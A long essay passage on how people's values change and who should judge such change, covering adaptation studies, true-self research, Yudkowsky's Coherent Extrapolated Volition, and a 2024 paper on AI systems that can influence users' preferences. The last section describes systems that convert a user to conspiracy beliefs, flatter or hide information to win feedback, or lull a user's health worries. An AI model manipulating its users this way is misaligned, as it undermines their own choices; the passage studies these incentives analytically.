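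### Disability from outside and inside

Predictions can differ greatly from later judgements. Gerhart and colleagues (1994), in *Quality of life following spinal cord injury*, asked emergency doctors, nurses and technicians to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, whereas 92% of people who had such an injury were glad.

The emergency staff were clearly bad at predicting what they would say if they were injured. One explanation is that they pictured the accident and the wheelchair but left out the friendships, work and jokes that fill an ordinary day. If people with injuries have discovered that this life is better than it looks from outside, their judgement should count for more. Another explanation is that people with injuries have lowered their expectations or come to value different things, as the fox did with the grapes. Both could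 be true of the same person. The two percentages fit either explanation. Being glad to be alive is also a low standard, which someone could meet while wishing every day that the accident hadn't happened.

A colostomy diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, and surgeons can sometimes reverse it. In *Misremembering Colostomies?*, Smith and colleagues (2006) found that patients whose colostomies had been reversed rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did.

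Mill would presumably have wanted to hear from the former patients, since they had lived with the colostomy and then without it. If current patients have discovered that the condition isn't so bad, it is odd that people seem to lose this knowledge once they recover. This is some evidence that current patients have adapted instead. But the question mark in the paper's title is justified, because former patients may have forgotten how well they coped and remember mainly the surgery and the embarrassment. In that case, it is the current patients who know what living with a colostomy is like.

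None of this allows doctors or anyone else to dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives. Adaptation can improve a person's life as well as change how they rate it, as when a man who can no longer play football learns to enjoy chess.

### Improvement and the true self

Many people seem to share the young Russian's intuition that he would cease to exist if he lost his ideals. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked participants to imagine someone after one part of his mind had changed, and to judge how far he was still the same person. Changes in moral traits made the most difference, more than losing memories or acquiring new tastes. They later found a similar pattern among people who knew patients with neurodegenerative diseases. The patients who no longer seemed themselves were mainly those whose moral character had changed, and memory loss had no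 measurable effect.

How people view a change also depends on whether it is for better or worse. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, found that people associate another person's improvements, but not declines, with that person's core identity. They also found that observers' own moral values influenced what they took someone's true self to be. Molouki and Bartels (2017), in *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, reported that people see improvements in themselves as less of a threat to remaining the same person than changes for the worse.

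These results help to explain why readers react differently to the Russian and to the aristocrat who comes to pity the peasants. Both men change by about the same amount, but readers who share the Russian's ideals will think that he loses his true self in middle age, while the aristocrat's true self finally emerges.

The same tendency could distort a person's judgement of her own change:

1. A convert acquires new values, and by those values the change looks like an improvement.
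2. Because it looks like an improvement, it feels like becoming who she really was all along.
3. She then cites this feeling as a further reason to think that the change was good.

The third step counts the same evidence twice. Her sense of having found herself may be sincere, but if it comes from the values under dispute, it is not evidence for them beyond her approval. A member of Elsa's jazz cult could say the same just as sincerely. Her earlier self can make a similar mistake when she judges a future change by her present values, sees it as a decline, and concludes that it would destroy her. That conclusion then seems like a second objection to the change.

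This might also explain part of the end of history illusion. Wright and colleagues suggest that people may see self-improvement as uncovering who they were always capable of being, and so may not count it as personality change. Someone who expects to become kinder could then truthfully say she expects to stay the same person.

Strohminger and Nichols's results concern what people believe about identity, and a philosopher who thinks that memory makes someone the same person can say that most people are wrong. The tendency to identify with improvements is harmless when the change really is an improvement, but it becomes a problem when someone relies on feeling true to herself to judge whether the change is an improvement.

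### Changed values or unreliable answers

All these studies treat a difference between two answers as a sign of change. But people sometimes answer the same question differently for no good reason. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to find out how often this happens with a serious moral choice, because designers who train AI systems on people's moral preferences usually collect those preferences only once.

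Participants saw pairs of imaginary patients who both needed a kidney and chose which should get the only one available. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, years of life to be gained, past violent crimes and drinking habits. Participants could take part in up to five sessions, usually about two days apart, with 60 pairs in each. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognize the repeated pairs.

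Of the 1,410 people who took part, the researchers analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features were evenly split. They also tended to be less consistent if they used many features or took a long time to answer.

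These rates alone are not evidence that people's values changed. Someone with fixed values who slips on one question in ten would be inconsistent about 10% of the time. To look for changes in values, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, estimating how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then measured how often, beyond chance, a person's models from two sessions predicted the same choice across 10,000 random pairs of patients. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew.

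They divided participants at the midpoint of each measure, which gave four groups.

| | Models agree across sessions | Models disagree across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent answers** | 147 people, who relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them | 49 people, who did the same but began by using more features |
| **Inconsistent answers** | 55 people, who kept using many features in much the same way | 153 people, who kept using many features but changed how much each one counted |

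Noise is most likely to explain the varied answers of the 55 people in the bottom left, because their priorities apparently didn't change. The 153 in the bottom right might have been changing their values or answering carelessly. Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so a person who often answered at random would appear to have different priorities in every session. The 153 also answered faster than the 55, which is consistent with carelessness.

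There is some evidence of a real trend. The researchers trained a model on a person's answers from one session and used it to predict her later ones. If the people in the bottom right were only making random slips, the model should make errors about equally often on answers given soon afterwards and much later. Instead, its errors became more frequent as more questions went by when it was trained on the first, third or fourth session. For the second session, the trend fell just short of statistical significance. So something was shifting, though it could have been boredom with the questions about kidneys.

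Even the most consistent people are hard to interpret. They came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because making choices had taught them what they cared about, or perhaps because they were tired and wanted a shortcut. Only the first kind of change would be worth respecting. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which it was from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. That would help, but like the idealist in finance, people may give reasons that only excuse the change.

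The study followed laypeople for days rather than years. They knew that no real patient would get a kidney, and none of them had a transformative experience. But the study provides a baseline for the wider debate. If up to a fifth of people's answers to a hard moral question can vary within two weeks, a researcher who finds a similar difference between answers given before and after parenthood can't assume that parenthood caused it.

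### Which positions lose ground

The earlier self's refusal is weakest when it rests on a forecast. A person who says "I would never want that" may be overlooking how much she will change, and may have ignored whatever she couldn't imagine. The pacifist's refusal doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on a guess about how he would like his new life. An open-ended wish to grow carries less weight than it seemed to, because people who have such wishes tend to forget that they could get worse.

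The later self's authority is also open to doubt. She claims it because she has known both lives, but she may underrate the old one, and her feeling of having become herself may come from her new values. This supports Harman's view that being glad is evidence only when we know where the gladness comes from. It also raises practical problems for anyone who wants to count every self, as Pettigrew does. Blandine's old diary would be a better guide to what she used to want than her answer today. And the spinal injury figures show how hard it is to put two selves on one scale when their ratings may reflect different standards.

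An informed adviser could correct many of these mistakes by telling people how often others in their position changed and what they themselves said in the past. That is a reason to want such advice, but it doesn't solve the problems Sobel and Rosati raised about such advisers.

Better psychology could help the earlier self predict and the later self remember more accurately without making them agree. With a perfect forecast of her new values and an exact record of her old ones, a person would still have to work out which self should decide, like Pettigrew's woman who knew everything about adoption.

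## How extrapolated volition divides authority between the present and the idealized self

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky (2004) considered what a superintelligent AI should do if its designers could make it pursue any goal they chose. He tried to divide authority between what people want today and what they would want after long reflection. An AI system that served exactly what people want today would act on all their mistakes, but one that served what they would want after long reflection might act on values they don't recognize as theirs.

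Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should first work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI should act only where these improved people's wishes agree. He calls this an initial dynamic because the improved people might want a quite different system, in which case the AI should replace itself with that system.

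Yudkowsky starts with a simple example. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for A and his volition is for B. If someone gave him box A, the later Fred would be disappointed and wish he had chosen B. The present Fred already wants the diamond, and would have asked for B if he had known where it was. Both selves support box B because Fred needs only a factual correction, like the man with the bottle of petrol. If opening a box changed what Fred wanted, his two selves might support different boxes.

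### Whose judgement each clause uses

Imagining a person with more knowledge or faster thought moves authority to a later self. For more knowledge, the AI replaces the person's false beliefs with true ones and works out what they would then want. For faster thought, Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would, after another week's thought, prefer a simpler method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. The AI follows the later preference. This is harmless if she spends the week thinking about how to get a banana, but if she spends it thinking about what to live for, her aims may change, and the AI will follow the new ones.

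The clause about being more the people we wished we were returns some authority to the present self, because the idealization follows her wishes about her own character. The clause about extrapolating people as they wish also does this, because the AI must determine which of his desires Fred would like it to count before it determines what he wants.

But the present Fred may not keep this control for long. Yudkowsky points out that you can't ask how you would define wisdom if you were wiser, because the question already depends on a definition of wisdom. You can ask how you would define it if you knew more and thought faster, and then let that self choose the next definition. The extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self", so the present self chooses the first step and each new self can choose the next.

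Extrapolated volition asks what people would want if they had grown up further together. Yudkowsky doesn't want the AI to predict what you would think after years alone in a padded cell, since people form their values partly by talking to each other. Your extrapolated values may therefore depend on whom the AI includes in its prediction of those conversations.

### Fred and Steve

In a harder example, Fred has decided to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. Yudkowsky supposes that the AI examines Fred's mind and finds that Fred simply hates Steve and has rationalized the rest. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. No such beings exist, but the AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger even after he learned this. A Fred with less hatred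 would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

The horror of the less hateful Fred isn't enough to support this conclusion, because if the AI reduced Fred's compassion instead, the resulting Fred might be horrified that he had ever hesitated. The two cases differ because the present Fred wants to lose his hatred but not his compassion. Yudkowsky relies on such judgements. He doesn't want programmers to specify that compassion is good and hatred bad, because people already make that judgement and the AI can extrapolate it along with everything else.

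If Fred were proud of his hatred and had no principle against acting on it, his present values would give the AI much less reason to discount it. He would be like a contented murderer who refuses a pill that would make him a pacifist.

### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far the AI should trust an extrapolation. One is distance, which covers how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to her current self and how firm the steps leading to it are.

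- At short distance, she would readily agree if someone explained it.
- At medium distance, she would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious.
- At long distance, her present self would find it incomprehensible, like Carlsmith's arrangement of light and tiny mirrors.

Choosing box B is at short distance for Fred, and sparing Steve is at medium distance.

Distance is partly a test of whether someone could persuade the present self. At short distance, the person who agrees is more or less the present self. At medium distance, she has had years of education, which may have changed her values as well as her beliefs. If the conclusion then seems obvious to her, she may be judging by the values the education gave her, so the test has begun to rely on the later self's approval.

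Spread, the second measure, is high when the AI can't predict what a person would want. Clare's volition is spread, for example, if her informed selves disagree about the convent. Muddle is inconsistency, as when you would refuse a banana if you got one and complain if you didn't. Pettigrew's Cheragh is muddled because she will regret either choice about her novel. When spread and muddle are too high, Yudkowsky wants the AI to stop and call a programmer, or shut down safely, instead of guessing.

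Yudkowsky thinks human helpers should act only on short-distance extrapolations, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. If Fred, the person being helped, still disagrees after hearing the argument, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to a superintelligent AI. Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish will kill him, Fred orders it to stop answering back, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between this and shooting Fred.

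### Warnings and commands

Yudkowsky proposes that distance and spread should weaken an idealized self's commands much faster than its warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for no reason anyone alive can understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

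A warning against one of 100 options leaves you 99 to choose from, whereas a command to take one leaves you no choice. A mistaken warning therefore tends to do less harm than a mistaken command.

This doesn't hold for every warning. If distant selves objected to a vaccine for reasons nobody could grasp, obeying them would lead to deaths. Warnings can also add up, and 99 of them would leave you with one option. The proposal relies on a distant self's horror being good evidence of a mistake, which it wouldn't be if something like the pacifist's pill had produced that self.

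Yudkowsky gave this rule a smaller role within two days of writing it. He decided that such limits might make it too hard for the extrapolated people to improve on the programmers' design, because they would have to compromise even about how to stop compromising. He came to see the limits as possible features of a good society that the AI might later adopt, and thought the initial dynamic should include them only if they didn't obstruct its improvement. A present person therefore has no guarantee that her distant self will be limited to warning her.

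### Heroin, and a later version of the proposal

Years later, Yudkowsky commented online on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article about Sobel's objections and the parliament of possible selves. He wrote that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an AI to give him heroin because it can predict that reaction. He suggests that the AI should evaluate future experiences by his current values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he doesn't yet have, rather than simply give a future self's urges the force they would have for that self.

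This gives the present self more authority than parts of the 2004 essay did, where Yudkowsky wrote that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". But an addict would scream if someone took away his heroin. If the present self can use its values to discount that scream, it can also discount the protest of a later self who has learned something important.

Yudkowsky admits he hasn't solved Sobel's problem of comparing lives. The AI would need a model of Fred that has his concern for his future selves but not their cravings, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to build one.

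Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later web page on the proposal, describes three ways to extrapolate a person. The AI could give her more knowledge, let her consider more arguments, or give her more self-knowledge and, to some degree, more self-control. For example, someone may sincerely believe kindness is his reason for wanting to outlaw green shoes. If he saw a printout of his emotions, he might discover he is bitter towards people who wear them and change his mind.

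Arbital's version replaces the wish to be a better person with self-knowledge and self-control. In the 2004 version, Fred's wish to stop hating determined which way the AI would change him. Self-control doesn't provide a direction in the same way. If a woman feels torn between ambition and friendship, giving her ambitious side more control would produce a different idealized self than giving her affectionate side more control. Arbital calls it an open question which parts of a person should control the others. It also has no equivalent of the 2004 version's scale of distance.

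Extrapolated volition is consistent with the heroin comment that pleasure isn't enough. Giving a vegetarian pepperoni pizza doesn't count as helping her, even if it would taste best to her. The AI also isn't meant to simply predict what civilization will believe in a thousand years, because by then people might have accidentally put themselves into permanent bliss while trying to modify their brains. A change of values counts as progress if it comes from new facts, more arguments or better self-understanding. This fairly clearly excludes changes caused by heroin, but parenthood is less clear because people may learn some facts only through an experience that also changes what they want.

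### A mother who would become impartial

Nadia loves her two children more than anything, and she also thinks she should do more for strangers. Suppose an AI predicts that if she studied ethics and lived among very poor families for many years, she would come to care about every child equally, give her own children no more than anyone else's, and see her old devotion as favouritism. Nadia is appalled by this prediction, but the Nadia she would become approves of the change.

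| Clause | Whose judgement it uses | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | The reflected Nadia's | Impartiality, if learning the facts would lead her there |
| Thought faster | The reflected Nadia's | Impartiality, if the arguments for it persuade her |
| Were more the people we wished we were | The present Nadia's | More generosity to strangers, without losing her devotion |
| Had grown up farther together | That of a Nadia who has reflected with others | Impartiality only if it survives her life among other people, including her children |
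| Extrapolated as we wish | The present Nadia's, at least at first | Leaving out whatever would wear away her love |

The recommendations conflict because Nadia's love for her children isn't a mistake of fact. Yudkowsky's order of questions favours the present Nadia, since the AI asks which desires to count before it asks what she wants. But if the process repeats, a Nadia who is halfway to impartiality will decide which desires count next time, and she may no longer want to protect her special love for her children. The present Nadia might authorize this if she cares more about following good arguments than about which conclusions they reach.

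Distance doesn't settle the conflict either. The result isn't at short distance, because Nadia wouldn't readily agree with it, or at long distance, because she fully understands it. It could be at medium distance if enough education would make impartiality seem obvious to her, but then the education would have changed the person giving the verdict. A result that a person fully understands and still rejects doesn't fit anywhere on the scale.

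On the view in the heroin comment, Nadia would judge the change by her present values and would probably refuse it. A man who opposed votes for women could refuse a change for the better on the same grounds.

The AI needn't act on Nadia's extrapolated values. If she becomes impartial in some possible futures but not in others, Yudkowsky wants it to leave her options open. It would also look for agreement between her extrapolated values and those of the rest of humanity, and a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might count for more than a weak, muddled one held by 60%. This makes it less likely that one person's strange conclusion will be imposed on everybody, but it doesn't protect against that conclusion if most people would reach it too.

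### When every small step is acceptable

Perhaps Nadia could change a little at a time and stop at the last step she endorses at the time. She might begin by giving slightly more to strangers, which she already wants to do. The AI would never take her past a point she objected to.

Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, describes how a series of changes, each approved by the self who makes it, can lead to values the original self would have rejected. Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him a murderer, even for a million dollars. But he accepts a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder, because he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. Suppose that at each stage Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5 percentage points less reluctant than he is at that point. He originally means to stop at 95% of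 his initial reluctance, but at 95% he is happy to go to 90%, and at 90% to 85%. After 100 pills he has 100 million dollars and no reluctance left.

In *Values determined by “stopping” properties* (2018), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that this is a general problem with extrapolation. If the process ends when a person no longer wants to change, the stopping rule depends only on her final state, not on where she began or how she got there, so her values can drift without limit. His earlier *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* (2013) illustrates this with a fairly altruistic person who makes a series of apparently rational improvements to himself and ends up destroying all life.

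Alexander's remedy is to choose an arbitrary line and commit to stopping there. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Like the young Russian's document, this protects the first self's values from later selves who want to move the line. Choosing a line is easier for Gandhi than for Nadia, because he knows what the pills do. She is reflecting partly to find out which changes would be improvements, so her line might rule out one of them.

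Armstrong would rather penalize extrapolations for moving too far from a person's starting values. A reader objected that distant values needn't be bad. He valued literature and democracy, but wouldn't mind if his descendants replaced them with something incomprehensible, as long as they were happy and didn't suffer much. One reply in the discussion was to measure distance by what the change would cost on the original values:

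d(U, V) = E_U(U) − E_V(U)

Here U is the person's present values and V is her possible new ones. E_U(U) is how well things go, measured by U, if someone acts to promote U. E_V(U) is how well they go, still measured by U, if someone acts to promote V instead. For the child-free person in the first numerical case and the parent she might become, the distances are 6 and 7, the margins by which each self prefers her own life. A penalty based on this measure therefore gives weight to the earlier self's objection, but someone still has to decide how much weight, as with the weights in Pettigrew's formula.

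Readers of Armstrong's 2013 post discussed another test, whether the first self would accept the last one directly if she had the facts. This would stop Gandhi, because he can foresee the murders. One commenter considered letting the two selves exchange only written conditional statements with probabilities, so that the last self couldn't brainwash the first. But he wasn't sure how many racists would give up their racism on such evidence. Another commenter thought we might have to accept that a racist's values wouldn't extrapolate to anything better.

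Allowing more persuasion creates a different problem. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, observes that we accept a pleasant ten-minute conversation but strongly object to brainwashing, and asks what happens if they become the same thing. If an AI could change a person's core values by talking to her, her agreement after an explanation would show very little, even at short distance. People might also persuade themselves. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points out that someone who explores a possible future could become so enamoured of it that she overwrites her own objections.

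### Whether reflected values should bind present people

Yudkowsky's main reason for giving the values we would hold on reflection authority over our present ones is moral progress. Many people alive in 2004 could remember when black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and he suspects that some practice we now think normal is as bad. An AI that preserved our present values might preserve that practice. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have made a superintelligence promote glorious deaths in battle if they had built one and programmed in their own values.

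Yudkowsky accepts that a better future may look terrible to people today. Even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and he thinks it certain that something in a good future would horrify us. Armstrong disagrees. He says that if an outcome is good, we should be able to tell now that it is at least acceptable, perhaps with some oddities.

If a good future and a bad one would both horrify us, our horror is no better as evidence than the gratitude of a man who has taken the pacifist's pill. But some horrors are easier to overcome by argument than others. Someone could have defended interracial marriage to a horrified abolitionist by appealing to his belief in equal rights. It is hard to see which of our values could support a universe full of paperclips, a standard example of what a badly designed AI might produce.

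The difference between present and idealized selves matters if a present-day person has to make the final check. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital illustrates the risks by imagining the ancient Greeks in this role. They might reject a good future because it lacked glorious deaths, or refuse on principle to look and miss an error that turned the world into paperclips. Arbital also suggests letting extrapolated versions of the project's contributors accept or reject the outcome. Their judgement might be better, but they would be idealized selves too, so they wouldn't give present people an independent check.

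Christian Rovner, one of Yudkowsky's readers, objected that the proposal could coerce people whose extrapolated values were in the minority. Yudkowsky agreed but still refused to write in a list of rights, because he thought at least three out of ten rights on it would be wrong. He added that a collective system could later give individuals control over their own lives, but a system that began with individual control could not become collective.

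Idealized selves might also be cruel. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one way of letting extrapolated people bargain, in which a lottery makes one of them dictator if they can't agree. Suppose 1% of them sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore give the 1% control of all resources in exchange for not being harmed. Yudkowsky concludes that the bargaining must not start from such a lottery. The broader dispute was still going in May 2026, when readers of the online forum LessWrong were discussing a post entitled *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*.

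Carlsmith's objection is that idealized selves are only advisers, and it would apply even if they were all kind and all agreed. Ammann's account of legitimate change raises a further difficulty: if the AI only predicts Nadia's years of reflection, she never lives through them and so can't stop or redirect the change.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that extrapolated volition has moral authority. He says he would have no obligation to bring his opinions into line with it, and he expects people's direct votes to replace it as they become wiser. But he thinks the AI shouldn't argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they might stop working out their own views and just ask the machine. This weakens the protection that was supposed to come from considering distance, meaning how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present person. The AI could act on something a person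 would agree to if it were explained, without explaining it. The person would then have no chance to hear the argument and reject it, though Yudkowsky thinks that rejection would settle the matter if the helper were human.

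## What an AI system should serve when its user's preferences change

Yudkowsky designed extrapolated volition for a hypothetical superintelligence, but people can also change while they use ordinary AI systems. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a thought experiment about Alice, a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

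The assistant is in much the same position as the young Russian's wife, except that it may have helped to change Alice, while the wife did nothing to make her husband lose his ideals. Suppose its developers trained it to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

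### A model in which the user can change

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system acts, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function gives the step a score. A policy is a rule for how to act in each situation, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total score. This model has only one reward function, just as the expected-value formula has only one u.

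Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state the user could be in. A cognitive state covers everything that affects how she scores the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. They call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of possible world states, Θ the set of the user's possible cognitive states, and A the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next world state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the action. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the user in cognitive state θ gives when action a takes the world from s to s′. Each self can score any step, including steps that happen while she is in a different cognitive state, so today's Alice can have a view about what the assistant does for tomorrow's Alice.

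In the paper's main example, a system decides each day whether to expose Bob to conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a believer the next day. If it doesn't, he is his ordinary self. His two selves score the system's actions like this:

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

No policy is best by both selves' scores, so we have to choose whose scores the system should add up. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that make this choice differently. In the formulas below, which simplify their notation, xₜ is what happens at step t, θₜ is the user's cognitive state at that step, R(θ, xₜ) is the score that self θ gives xₜ, and E is the expected value.

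They also define a system as influencing a user if her cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best under that objective influences the user, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Serving the initial preferences

The first objective uses the scores of the user as she was at the start:

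maximize E[ Σₜ R(θ₀, xₜ) ]

If Bob starts as his ordinary self, three days of conspiracy theories score −300 and three days of inaction score 30, so the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a believer when developers learn his preferences, three days of conspiracy theories score 300. If he then lost interest, the highest-scoring policy would be to turn him back into a believer, whatever he now wanted. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically relearning Bob's preferences might not prevent it, because a believer will keep asking for the same material.

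A system that serves someone's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them, as another of the paper's examples shows. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but thinks he should drink two, and he always falls one unit short of his target. His initial preferences score drinking one unit at −1 and drinking two at 0. The system can therefore raise this initial score by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. Charlie then drinks the amount he originally wanted to, but his new, anxious preferences score it at −5.

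The earlier self has a strong claim to refuse a change, but Charlie wasn't refusing one. Under this objective, his original goal permits the AI to turn him into someone who will achieve it, even if that person is miserable.

### Serving the preferences of the moment

We could instead let each self score the days it lives through:

maximize E[ Σₜ R(θₜ, xₜ) ]

Over three days, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100 on the first day and 100 on each of the other two, for a total of 100, while doing nothing scores 30. The system turns him into a believer because the later scores outweigh his objection on the first day. Over only two days it would do nothing, because showing him the theories would score 0 and doing nothing would score 20.

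Bob could try to prevent this by scoring the first day at −1,000, but the believer could answer by raising his own score to 1,000 a day. Adding the scores assumes that both selves use the same scale and gives each a reason to exaggerate.

Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time come close to this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They also prove that in simple cases, with two cognitive states and one irreversible change, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by changing the user if she would then give higher scores on average in the long run.

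It may do so even if both selves would rather it didn't:

| | Influence | No influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original self | 0 | 5 |
| Influenced self | 20 | 25 |

Each self prefers no influence, by 5 points. But over three days the system scores 15 by leaving the user alone, and 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 by influencing her on the first two days and stopping on the last. Carroll and colleagues think it should respect what the selves agree on. Pettigrew took the opposite view of the man who preferred to adopt under every set of his values but would value his whole life far less if he did. Someone could accept both verdicts by holding that an outsider should change a person only if her selves agree to it and she would value her life more. The user's selves don't agree to the influence, and the man would value his life less if he adopted.

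A more drastic remedy is to stop the system from planning ahead, so that at each step it maximizes only E[ R(θₜ, xₜ) ]. It will then not try to change the ordinary Bob, because a reward of 10 is better than −100, but it will keep feeding conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believes them. It may also choose clickbait to get an immediate click, even if the user trusts it less later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this.

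It can also be hard to tell whether a system plans ahead. In 2016 YouTube's system chose each video by predicting how long the person would keep watching during that session. If developers repeatedly retrain a system like this on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up making the same choices as a long-term planner.

### Serving the final preferences

People often understand an experience better afterwards, which is a reason to let the user judge everything at the end. With H steps in total, the objective is:

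maximize E[ Σₜ R(θ_H, xₜ) ]

Even if the system has only one day with Bob, it does best by converting him. He would end the day as a believer and score it at 100, whereas his ordinary self would score a day of inaction at 10. His initial objection is given no weight, so the system doesn't need more time to make up for it.

Under some simplifying assumptions, Carroll and colleagues argue, reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles this objective. Developers who use this common method for training chatbots ask people to compare finished answers and reward the chatbot for the ones they prefer. By the time someone compares two answers, she has read both, and each may have worked on her. The chatbot can therefore gain by flattering her, sounding authoritative or hiding information. (The same method also resembles the objective without planning, if we count a whole answer as one step.)

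### Preferences the system did not shape

If the trouble is that the system shapes its own judges, we could use the selves the user would have had without it:

maximize E[ Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ if the system does nothing) × R(θ, xₜ) ]

The system can't alter these probabilities, so it gains nothing by producing a grateful user. But the selves that would have arisen anyway may not be good judges. Suppose Bob's friends are conspiracy theorists, and without the system he would have a 40% chance of becoming one by a certain day. Showing him conspiracy theories on that day scores 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20, and doing nothing scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34. The system should therefore convert him, although he would probably not have become a conspiracy theorist without it. It would also push Charlie to aim for three units of water, because his natural self still wants to drink two.

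A stricter version forbids the system from influencing the user at all. The system maximizes her scores at each moment, but it can choose only policies under which her cognitive states develop exactly as they would have without it. This protects Bob and Charlie, but it also rules out a tutor that makes a student curious or a therapy chatbot that helps someone stop hating himself. In most of the paper's examples, the system may do nothing at all.

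### Agreement across selves

Carroll and colleagues propose another objective, ParetoUD, that allows influence if no self objects. Write EU_θ(π) for the expected total score that self θ gives to policy π. A policy is unambiguously desirable if:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ in Θ

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. Their example is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. With invented numbers, Taylor's possible selves might score the options like this:

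| | Staying stuck | Cook | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor now | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 3 | 8 |

All three selves prefer either career to staying stuck, so the system may encourage Taylor towards either one. It doesn't need to put the selves' scores on a common scale, because each self compares only its own scores.

Bob's selves agree on much less. Θ contains every self that some policy could produce, so the believer has a veto even if he never exists. His preferences could block a policy of teaching Bob to recognize false claims. Pettigrew leaves merely possible selves out of his sum, but ParetoUD lets any of them stop the system from acting. When a system has more ways of changing its user, more selves can object, so the rule most restricts the systems with the most power over people. That may be good if we fear these systems, but it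 also makes them less useful.

Nor is inaction neutral. The believer scores it at −100 and can't veto it, because inaction is the standard for judging everything else.

### One set of numbers, two stories

The remaining objective picks one privileged self, θ*, and uses only its scores:

maximize E[ Σₜ R(θ*, xₜ) ]

Extrapolated volition fits here, with the idealized self as the privileged one. The system leaves Bob alone if θ* is his ordinary self and converts him if θ* is the believer. Picking the right self requires the value judgement we hoped the objective would supply. And if θ* were Charlie's initial self, the system would still make him anxious.

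Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once a nudge has energized her, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she would be tired again.

Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, and the actions have the same effects on which self comes next, so any objective that depends only on these features must treat the two alike. If it protects Bob from conspiracy theories, it also leaves Diana on the couch. Some people would approve of nudging Diana because her energized self better represents what she cares about, though others would find it paternalistic. Hardly anyone would defend converting Bob on the same grounds.

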